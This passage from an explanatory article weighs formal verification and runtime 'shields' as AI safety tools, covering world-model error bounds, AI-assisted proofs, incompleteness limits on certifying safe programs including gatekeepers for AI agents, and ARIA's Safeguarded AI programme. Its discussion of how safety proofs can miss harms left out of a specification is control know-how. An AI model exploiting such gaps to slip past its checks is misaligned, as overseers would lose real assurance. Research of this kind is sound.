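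The accuracy of the world model also matters in this debate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. Engineers can try to estimate ε from observations, but they have no comparable figure for the chance that the specification omits a hazard.

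### Cheaper proofs

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Progress has been much faster for ordinary software, where formal verification used to take years of expert work but has required much less since 2025. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that coding agents could bring similar proofs to the infrastructure around AI systems, for instance to guarantee which resources a process can read.

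When proofs take less time, the specification becomes a larger share of the work. Suppose a project spends 20 hours on its specification and 80 on its proof, and AI makes the proof ten times faster. The specification's share rises from 20 to 71 per cent, since 20/(20 + 8) ≈ 0.71. These numbers are invented, and AI may speed up the specification too, but so far it has been better at proving a stated property than at identifying which property to prove.

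Proof also has limits that no amount of progress will remove. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) defines a program P as safe if it never commits a violation, whatever its input x and however many steps s it runs:

Safe(P) := ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

No procedure can classify every program as safe or unsafe by this definition, and some safe programs have no proof of safety. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit that holds for any sound verification system, regardless of its computing power. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends this line of work to programs that act as gatekeepers for AI agents.

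These theorems are about programs in general and do not apply to a basic shield, because a computer can always solve the shield's finite game given enough time and memory. Designers can also choose programs that are easy to verify. The difficulty of specification remains in both cases, because *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* also makes adequate definitions a condition for trusting any safety proof. If Viol leaves out a kind of harm, Safe(P) can be true of a harmful program.

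Some research funding has meanwhile moved towards areas with clearer specifications. Dalrymple led a programme on guaranteed safety at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled the part meant to develop a general-purpose workflow. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) described a broader mathematical toolkit in its place, for uses such as checking software and hardware. In 2026 ARIA announced a shift towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in both fields can often say exactly what a component must do, although ARIA may have chosen these fields for other reasons.

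### Which part is harder for which task

The hardest part differs from task to task. The entries below are judgements based on the examples above, not measurements.

| Task | Writing the property | Modelling the environment | Computing the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hot-water tank | Short, but easy to leave incomplete | Easy | Under a second |
| Ten tanks with linked valves | Short | Easy | Infeasible unless someone splits the problem |
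| Drones that must not hit each other | Short | Harder in wind | Hard for large fleets |
| A car that must not hit pedestrians | Short | Hard, because people are unpredictable | Hard |
| A car that must drive considerately | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| A household robot that must not harm anyone's interests | No agreed definition | Hard | Cannot begin |

Rozier's argument fits best where a system affects many people in many ways. The argument that computation is the bottleneck is strongest where everyone agrees on the hazard but the system has many interacting parts or the shield can't observe all of them. A short property is clearly better than a complete reward function if people can define the hazard by a measurement, such as a distance or a water level, and can handle whatever the property leaves out in other ways.

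The difficulties also make each other worse. Adding a rule against scalding to the tank's property requires a temperature in the model. With 100 temperature levels, the game grows from about 600 positions to 60,000, which is still easy to solve. For three linked tanks, it grows from 216 million to 216 trillion, far more than current methods can list. A team in that position may well drop temperature from the model to make synthesis possible, which removes the only label the shield could have used to prevent scalding.
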